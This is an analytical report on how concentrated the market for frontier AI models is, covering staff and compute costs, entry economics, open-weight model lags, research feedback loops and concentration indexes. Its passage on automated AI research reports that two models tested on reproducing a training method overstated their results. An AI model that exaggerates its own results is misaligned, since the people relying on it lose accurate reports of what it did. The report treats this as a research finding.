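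Researchers often move between developers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment histories, reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. These figures cover staff in general, and the few dozen people every developer wants to hire may behave differently.

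Meta tried to hire some of those people in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior roles came with such sums, and not as signing bonuses. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down Meta's offer of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million. Companies sometimes hire most of a startup's staff instead of buying the startup.

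The cost of compute helps explain offers like these. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, so an idea that saved 2 percent of it would have been worth $82 million in one year. MiniMax spent $142 million in nine months, and the same idea would have saved it less than $3 million. A researcher who makes training more efficient is therefore worth far more to a developer with a lot of compute, which can afford to pay accordingly. Researchers also want to work where they can run large experiments, and Korinek and Vipra note that employers use access to compute to recruit them. Because researchers want to work with one another too, new developers often have to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders.

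### Staff costs and compute costs

Even with such high pay, developers spend much more on compute than on staff. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown of three companies' expenses in millions of dollars, based on press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer and period | Research and training compute | Compute to serve users | Staff | Other | Compute share |
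|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900, including other | – | 70% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 | 57% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 | 62% |

MiniMax spent nearly four times as much on compute as on staff, and Z.ai nearly three times as much. Anthropic spent at least 2.3 times as much; the exact figure is unknown because the reports combine staff with other costs. Epoch AI thinks compute was also OpenAI's largest expense but found the reports on OpenAI's finances less clear.

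The Anthropic figures are rough. They assume a 2025 loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company later disclosed an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The two measures include different costs, but even if the whole difference were spent on staff, compute would still account for about 54 percent of expenses.

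### Newcomers and AI agents

Several newcomers have overcome the shortage of researchers by hiring from the leading companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to Contrary Research. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other laboratories. Within 17 months, xAI ranked among the top three developers on a popular leaderboard with its Grok-2 model. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough, though that is a demanding condition.

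More than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, according to a 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution. A developer can therefore train many of its own experts, at least if it can also learn from published research and other companies' models. The shortage of experienced researchers slows newcomers and raises their costs, but it has not kept them out.

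AI agents could lower the barrier further by doing part of the research. They already write code and run experiments, and a small team can rent them instead of hiring more engineers. But agents need compute to run and to carry out the experiments they propose. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A year of such growth would multiply it by about 4,000, so the pace can't last long. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower than those prices.

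A newcomer, however, has to pay full price, often to a company it hopes to compete with, and it can't rent models that the leaders keep for themselves. Agents therefore seem likely to replace much of the talent barrier with a compute barrier. Top researchers may still become more valuable. If agents make experiments easier to set up, a developer will have more of them to choose from, and will need people who can tell which ones deserve scarce compute. That would change if agents became better than people at choosing experiments, and the developers with the most compute would then have the least need to compete for staff.

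## What limits or sustains the number of frontier developers

### Fixed costs and the size of the market

A frontier model is very expensive to create and cheap to copy. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could leave room for fewer and fewer developers. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is a fixed cost that a developer pays before it has any customers. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each application, such as giving health advice. After that, the developer pays mainly for the compute used to answer each request. The more customers it has, the less of the fixed cost each one covers, which economists call economies of scale. There are also economies of scope. The same model can check code, edit text and plan holidays, so its developer can enter many industries without training a new model for each.

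Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Korinek and Vipra suspect rising costs helped persuade three startups to give up most of their independence in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. But better models also attract more spending, and a larger market can support more developers. Writing in November 2024, Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

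*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of what OpenAI's models cost to train: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4–5 million for GPT-3, $60–100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. In April 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. But OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and got a better model by putting more effort into the later stages of training.

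The table compares five models on a common scale. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations each training run took and scores the models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The cost estimates are based on an H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and renting for $2 an hour, so they show relative cost rather than what each developer paid.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Cost at the assumed price | ECI score |
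|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $29 million | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 148 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 about half a year later, with little more than 1 percent of the estimated training compute. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and it lists none for the leading closed models of early 2026. But even if the Grok 4 figure is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 used far less compute.

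A single training run is only a small part of the fixed cost of frontier development. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, the year it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ten runs the size of that model's would account for only 11 percent of that spending. The rest presumably paid for experiments, larger models and models that Anthropic had not yet released. DeepSeek's estimate of less than $6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases. Grogan treats it as the cost of training R1 and as proof that the leaders' high costs were never necessary. The estimate is good evidence that a follower's final run can be cheap, but a company could not reach the frontier on that budget.

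### A textbook model of entry

A standard economic model shows how costs and market size together determine the number of firms. Suppose *n* identical developers sell the same product, and each pays a fixed cost *F* and then a cost *c* for every unit it sells. At a price *p*, buyers purchase *S*(*a* − *p*) units in total, where *S* is the size of the market and *a* is the highest price any buyer would pay. Each developer decides how much to supply, taking the others' supply as given. The price then settles at *c* + (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1), and each developer earns *S*(*a* − *c*)²/(*n* + 1)² before paying its fixed cost. New developers enter until those earnings only just cover *F*, which gives:

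n + 1 = (a − c) × √(S/F)

Suppose the market starts with nine developers, so *n* + 1 is 10, and then the fixed cost quadruples while the market doubles. The right-hand side is multiplied by √(2/4), or about 0.71, so *n* + 1 falls to about 7.1 and the number of developers falls to about six. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real developers sell models that differ in quality. The square root appears because each new firm pushes the price down and makes every customer less profitable, which is why doubling the market doesn't double the number of firms.

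Since 2024, the market has grown at least as fast as costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The two companies' compute spending has been growing three- to fourfold a year. If the market grew 4.6-fold, as their revenue did in 2025, and fixed costs grew fourfold, the number of developers would rise from nine to nearly ten under the textbook model.

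In practice, newcomers have won little business. According to You and Bye, every other company whose main business is developing models was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. One reason is that developers choose how much to spend, whereas the textbook model treats the fixed cost as given. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when buyers reward higher quality, firms in a larger market spend more on quality. Fixed costs then rise with the market, so the number of firms can stay small however large the market becomes.

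Sutton's account fits frontier AI better than the textbook one. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for compute, which produces better AI. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, compares the industry to cloud computing, where several companies can succeed, but only if they can sustain massive investment.

Developers' spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. Once the leaders can no longer multiply their budgets every year, followers whose budgets are still growing quickly could narrow the gap. But a newcomer would still have to match the spending the leaders had already reached, and Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on compute.

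### Market tipping

A contested market tips when it settles on one or a few dominant firms. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. In many of those markets, a pioneer attracted a crowd of competitors, which accepted years of losses in the hope of monopoly profits. Most eventually gave up, and the survivors earned those profits. A price war may be part of this process, so it is weak evidence that a market will stay competitive.

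Korinek and Vipra attribute the dominance of digital platforms to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and users' reluctance to switch. Economies of scale are at least as strong in AI, since the cost of a leading model rises so quickly. Network effects are much weaker because ChatGPT, unlike Facebook, is about as useful to someone whether or not their friends use it. Data feedback exists in AI but does not seem to be the main source of better models, and it can even help a company that is behind.

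A stronger network effect could develop if AI assistants become platforms for other companies' software. Korinek and Vipra note that customers had built more than a hundred thousand custom versions of ChatGPT by late 2024, some of which linked to commercial services. If software makers build mainly for the most popular assistant and people choose the assistant with the most software, the leader will benefit from its size, much as Apple and Google do with their app stores.

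Users' reluctance to switch is harder to assess. A flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second chatbot, even one that would do some jobs better. Businesses can switch more easily if developers adopt common technical standards that let the same software send requests to several models. So far, reluctance to switch has not kept the leader ahead. OpenAI was far ahead at the start of 2025, when Anthropic's annual revenue rate was about $1 billion. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI. You and Bye caution that Anthropic counts the full price of models sold through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. But that difference can't account for most of a 65-fold increase.

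Customers also have less reason to settle on one supplier when the best models are similar. In November 2024, OpenAI's top model was 37 points ahead of Google's on a leaderboard in which users judge pairs of answers. By the leaderboard's formula, a model that leads by *d* points has this chance of winning a comparison:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 37-point lead in Elo rating gives a model only about a 55 percent chance of being preferred to its rival in a head-to-head comparison. Korinek and Vipra likened competition between such similar models to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of an additional unit, leaving nothing to pay for training. Developers can avoid this if their models differ or customers are slow to switch. A shortage of compute also helps them, because a company that can't serve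 more customers has little reason to cut its price.

### The research feedback loop

Better AI speeds up the work of building the next AI, a feedback loop that had no close equivalent in digital platforms. A developer whose internal models are better than its rivals' may finish the next model sooner and then use it to move further ahead. Korinek and Vipra think this could eventually create a monopoly, unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

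Their condition matters a great deal. In a simple example, the first generation of a model takes 12 months to build, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If it requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, although AI speeds up research just as much. In the faster case, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. That is impossible, so something else would have to become the bottleneck, most likely the compute needed for experiments.

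Even a powerful feedback loop does not necessarily lengthen the leader's lead in months. If two developers have the same compute and each one's speed depends only on the quality of its own models, the follower will reach each milestone as many months after the leader as before, because by then it will have the tools the leader had. The gap in capability will still widen. For the delay to grow, the leader needs an advantage that the follower won't have when it reaches the same point, such as control of scarce compute bought with the leader's higher revenue. The delay can shrink if the follower rents the leader's models or learns its methods.

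AI already does much of the work inside the leading companies. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier developers write code entirely through AI, and concludes that AI can automate a major component of AI research. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has inside knowledge and a stake in the answer. Research speeds up less than coding does. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings would show how quickly the human share of the work is shrinking.

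*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide which experiments to run, long a task for experienced researchers. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent carried the experiments out. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is strong evidence that AI models can help developers build better ones, because experimental compute is the likely bottleneck. A developer that needs less compute for each discovery can make more discoveries with the chips it has.

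AI models have been less successful at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent human-designed training method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The article argues that most tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

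Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI helps it develop new models. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

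Both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so a steady trend would be consistent with a large contribution from AI. But the October report deserves more weight on whether progress has sped up, because it is based on measurements over time.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate about runaway progress rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they recommend more experiments. The existing tests are also of little use for judging concentration, because they compare AI with human researchers. A runaway lead depends on how one developer compares with another, and all the leading developers have capable coding agents.

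### How other developers follow

Companies behind the frontier can save money by building on the leaders' work, for example by training on the outputs of a rival's model. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Training on existing answers costs much less than learning to produce them by trial and error. But someone has to build the better model first, so the practice helps more with catching up than with overtaking. Leaders can also make it harder by not releasing their best models.

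Published research also helps sustain the number of frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra note that most AI laboratories shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT's release, after which fierce competition made them more secretive. DeepSeek still publishes detailed technical reports. Its V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at each step, which reduces the compute needed by more than a factor of ten compared with using them all. DeepSeek also trained the model with less precise arithmetic that takes less computing power. Grogan points out that any research team can use these techniques. The leading developers can combine them with far more compute.

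Open-weight models let other companies skip pre-training. Since any cloud company can run one, competition pushes its price towards the cost of the compute. A closed developer can then charge extra only for what its own model does better, or for convenience and reliability. The supply of open-weight models depends on companies having a reason to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta made its money from advertising and was behind its rivals in AI when it released its first Llama model in February 2023, so it lost little revenue and gained a following. Meta has since kept at least one leading model closed. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service.

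*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2026. Epoch AI had reported a slightly shorter lag of three months the previous October. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparisons between individual models are less certain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but their margins of error overlap.

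The lag seems somewhat longer for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. None of these estimates fully reflects the leaders' position, because the leaders have stronger unreleased models.

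Grogan argued in March 2026 that open-weight models had reached frontier performance and that pre-training gave developers no lasting advantage. The measured lags of open-weight models contradict the first claim but partly support the second, since a closed model keeps its technical lead for less than a year. Grogan also thought frontier developers' valuations were unsustainable. So far, however, customers have paid a great deal for a lead of a few months, and investors have followed them. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to more than a trillion dollars later that year.

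A lag that stays the same in months can still mean a wider gap in capability if progress speeds up. Suppose that the input behind the best models, counting both compute and better methods, grows by a factor *g* each year. A leader that is *m* months ahead then has this many times the follower's input:

gap = g^(m/12)

If input grows fourfold a year, a seven-month lag is a 2.2-fold gap in input, and if it grows tenfold, the gap is 3.8-fold. A four-month lag at those growth rates would be a gap of 1.6 or 2.2 times. The research feedback loop could therefore favour the leader over followers even if their lag in months never grew. How much the gap matters depends on the use. A customer-service department may not notice it, while a company defending its network against a better-equipped attacker probably would.

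### Four possible markets, and a possible bust

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the market, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital a company needs to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications |
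| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general purposes | Low | Companies with special data or links to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers |

Gahntz argues that, of four scenarios, only Big AI would justify the frontier developers' valuations, because it is the only one in which they could expect oligopoly profits. Sellers of chips and compute benefit in all four. The supply of chips and compute could therefore be highly concentrated even if there were many model developers.

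The scenarios may describe different parts of the same market. The newest models for difficult work look like Big AI, since few companies can build them and customers pay extra for them. Work that a six-month-old model can do is closer to Generic AI, because businesses can choose among several cheap open-weight models. Brent Crude AI may be the least stable of the four, because it combines interchangeable products with high fixed costs, and competitors in Bertrand's model cannot pay for training under those conditions. Oil companies can survive them because each has a limited number of wells, and AI developers currently have a limited number of chips. If compute became plentiful, some developers would probably have to merge or leave the market.

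A financial crash could also reduce the number of frontier developers. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like those of the American railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the railroad failures of the 1890s, J. P. Morgan and other bankers reorganised bankrupt lines into a few large systems. In AI, a developer that had promised to buy more compute than it could afford might have to sell itself, or its best staff might leave. The likely buyers would be companies with profits from other businesses. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues that their wealth lets these companies absorb short-term losses while they look for profitable uses of AI.

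The hyperscalers are more exposed to a crash than they used to be. Until recently, according to Fortune (2026), investors were reassured that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta paid for much of the boom out of their own profits. Investors also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money easily from stock-market listings or Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' capital spending at several times its 2021 level, and Epoch AI expected it to exceed their operating cash flow by the autumn. A crash would hurt them too, but most of them could fall back on advertising, software or retail, while OpenAI and Anthropic could not.

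A bust might make it easier for newcomers to enter by leaving behind cheap chips and unemployed researchers. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that others could also build on the open-weight models left behind, if regulation supports such models. Its overall outlook is pessimistic, however, because it argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms widely are missing this time.

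Baker (2026) writes in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that China's index of AI and technology shares had fallen 40 percent by the start of November, even as Chinese models were taking a growing share of world use. A developer can survive a fall in share prices as long as customers or lenders keep paying for its compute. But the Chinese index was worth only $1.2 trillion before its fall, compared with well over $25 trillion for AI-related companies in total. A comparable fall in the United States would destroy far more wealth, and Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute it has committed to buy.

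## What market data show about concentration

The market for AI models looks fragmented by some measures and close to a duopoly by others. Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,149 from one day's usage, well below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the index at 2,086. The index is more than twice as high when calculated from revenue.

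| What is counted | Period | Source | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases, by developer | 2025 | Akimitsu | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, by developer | 20 July 2026 | Akimitsu | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Estimated market shares, by developer | January–March 2026 | Du | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Revenue, by developer | Summer 2026 | Calculated below | about 4,350 | 2.3 |
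| Model releases, by country | January–July 2026 | Akimitsu | 5,539 | 1.8 |

### Usage

Akimitsu's usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software makers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and developers usually bill by the token. On 20 July 2026, the largest developer's models handled 19 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and no other developer's reached 16 percent. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 percent, and models from American developers handled 33 percent.

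OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it handles just under 1 percent of the work customers buy from language models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it served a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which sells businesses access to models, processed about as many in the second quarter alone. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at startups. Nearly half of their recent tokens went to programming and about 15 percent to role-play. The data don't cover ChatGPT use or businesses' direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter also charges a 5.5 percent fee on credits, which gives companies that spend heavily on one model a reason to buy directly from its developer.

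*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. It doesn't use OpenRouter data, partly because those figures lean towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. The share going to developers outside the top 20 has since risen from about 20 percent to more than half. This is good evidence that open-weight development has spread out, but it excludes closed models, and a single download may serve one user or a million.

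Token counts also don't reflect price. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured ability. If Chinese models on OpenRouter cost a tenth as much per token as American ones, the Chinese models' 66 percent share of tokens would account for only about 17 percent of spending.

Even that money often goes to someone other than the developer. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter and released its weights on 26 August 2026. 张 reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* that 12 competitors were hosting the model a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai's. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days, although total use grew by 17 percent. When usage is counted by developer, all of those tokens are still attributed to Z.ai. DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent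 of what customers spend on its models.

Concentration can also be higher within particular uses than in the overall index. Demirer and colleagues calculated separate indexes for each kind of work on OpenRouter in 2025. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation nearly 8,000. They caution that these categories aren't necessarily markets in the legal sense. Translation, for example, needs relatively little capability, so many models could take over from the leader.

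Du's figures cover a longer period. The index falls from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share drops from 65 to 34 percent and DeepSeek's rises from zero to 13 percent. The decline is plausible because OpenAI had few serious rivals in early 2023, but the exact levels are less reliable because Du estimated market shares from proxies, without data on transaction volumes. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" based on the old US threshold of 2,500, but it is still highly concentrated under the current one.

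### Releases

Akimitsu counts releases using an Epoch AI list of frontier models that has 164 entries for 2025, far more than a strict definition of the frontier would allow. Counting releases gives GPT-5 the same weight as a model that hardly anyone uses. It also gives a company that publishes ten variants of a model ten times the share of a company that publishes one. The developer index of about 490 is therefore evidence that many organisations can build respectable models, but weak evidence of how many of them matter to customers.

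The country index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. It is necessarily higher than the developer index because it treats OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a single American unit, and the square of their combined share is larger than the sum of the squares of their individual shares. Grouping by country is appropriate for assessing which governments could restrict access to AI, but not for assessing whether a customer unhappy with OpenAI could switch to another developer.

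The 2026 country figure is also sensitive to small changes, since it covers only 23 models. A score of 5,539 corresponds to a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index by about 340 points. The 2025 figure is more reliable because it covers 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68, which gives an index between 4,040 and 4,150.

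### Entry and prices

The OECD's June 2026 brief on the models customers can buy counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. To find out which models are worth choosing, the OECD identifies the cheapest one at each level of quality. The number of developers with a model on this "AI Economic Frontier" rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stay on it for only a few months.

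A weak model can be on this frontier if it is cheap enough, so the eight developers aren't all competing for the same work. Most of the newcomers make open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but the number making closed models stayed at ten from April onward.

Prices have fallen quickly, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about once a year. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of a model as capable as the original GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. The two figures are compatible because the OECD's index covers the whole range of models, while the thousandfold figure is based on the cheapest model at a fixed level of ability. A customer satisfied with GPT-4's ability could have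 had most of that saving by repeatedly switching to cheaper suppliers.

Customers who always want the best model have saved much less per token. Du finds that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.5 years for the middle class. For flagship models, a steady decline explains only 3 percent of the variation in prices. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost 25 times as much per token as its GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*. On OpenRouter, the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models.

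A task can cost more even when tokens get cheaper. The OECD warns that AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price of a token falls by 80 percent and an agent uses ten times as many, the task costs twice as much as before, and with a hundred times as many it costs 20 times as much. Customers may be glad to pay this if the agent does a day's work for them, but their bills can rise steeply while the price index falls.

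### Revenue

Revenue is a better guide to which developers can pay for the next model than tokens or releases are. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database collects revenue figures from company statements and press reports. The table combines the latest summer figures for OpenAI and Anthropic with figures for six Chinese developers from Epoch AI's October study, as reported by 张. All the figures are annual rates, mostly extrapolated from a recent month.

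| Developer | Revenue, $ billion a year | Share, percent | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 56.0 | 3,140 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34.5 | 1,189 |
| ByteDance | 4 | 3.4 | 12 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.7 | less than 1 |
| Total | 116 | 100 | about 4,350 |

Some of these inputs are doubtful, but most of the doubts have little effect on the index. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) uses estimates from the research firm Rhodium Group to put DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million, which would barely move the index. Anthropic and OpenAI count cloud sales differently, which probably exaggerates the gap between them, but if their combined revenue were split equally, the index would still be about 4,120. With Parekh's later revenue figures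 for the two companies and Chinese revenue unchanged, the index would be 4,380.

The biggest omission is Google. It sells access to Gemini but also builds it into products that earn money in other ways, and Epoch AI has had to estimate its model revenue by comparing Gemini's web traffic and app data with those of ChatGPT and Claude. If Google's model revenue is *G* billion dollars a year, the index becomes:

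HHI = 10,000 × (5,853 + G²) / (116 + G)²

With $20 billion for Google, the index is about 3,380. It falls to a minimum of about 3,030 when Google's figure is around $50 billion, then rises because Google becomes a large part of the market. So no figure for Google alone could bring the index close to 1,800.

The concentration index depends on how broadly the market is defined. Exponential View, a research firm cited by You and Bye, estimated that the whole generative AI industry was earning $175 billion a year in June 2026. Dividing the same revenues by that total, and treating all other sellers as tiny, gives an index of about 1,910. But that total is too broad for a market in models because, as the firm's founder Azeem Azhar explained in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, it includes sales of applications and even what the developers spend on training compute. A narrower definition gives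 a higher index. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, which implies an index of at least 3,960.

The six Chinese developers together earn about $11 billion, roughly a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Rhodium Group added a seventh company, Kuaishou, and got a similar total of $10.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out some of the companies' AI revenue.

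A count of users would look very different. 张 reports that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has about 380 million monthly users and DeepSeek's has about 130 million. Few people pay for chatbots anywhere. About 5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users paid in 2025, as did about 6 percent of the monthly users of MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of that year. But Chinese subscriptions are cheaper. Z.ai charges about 79 yuan (roughly $12) a month, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. Chinese developers also lose more business to companies that host their open-weight models.

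### Turnover and switching

A concentration index for a single date doesn't show whether the same company stays on top. OpenAI's share of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic fell from about 70 percent at the start of 2026 to 38 percent by August. The index for these two companies alone fell only from 5,800 to about 5,280, even though Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Epoch AI had projected from earlier trends that Anthropic would catch up in August 2026, when each company would be earning about $43 billion. Anthropic was already earning well over that amount by the end of July.

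Turnover is even faster on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December, none of which existed in February, accounted for about 60 percent of use. The share of tokens from open-weight models rose from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent in December.

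Much of this turnover, however, is between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have attracted mostly new demand. A new model's rise to the top of the rankings is therefore weak evidence that its developer has taken customers from a rival.

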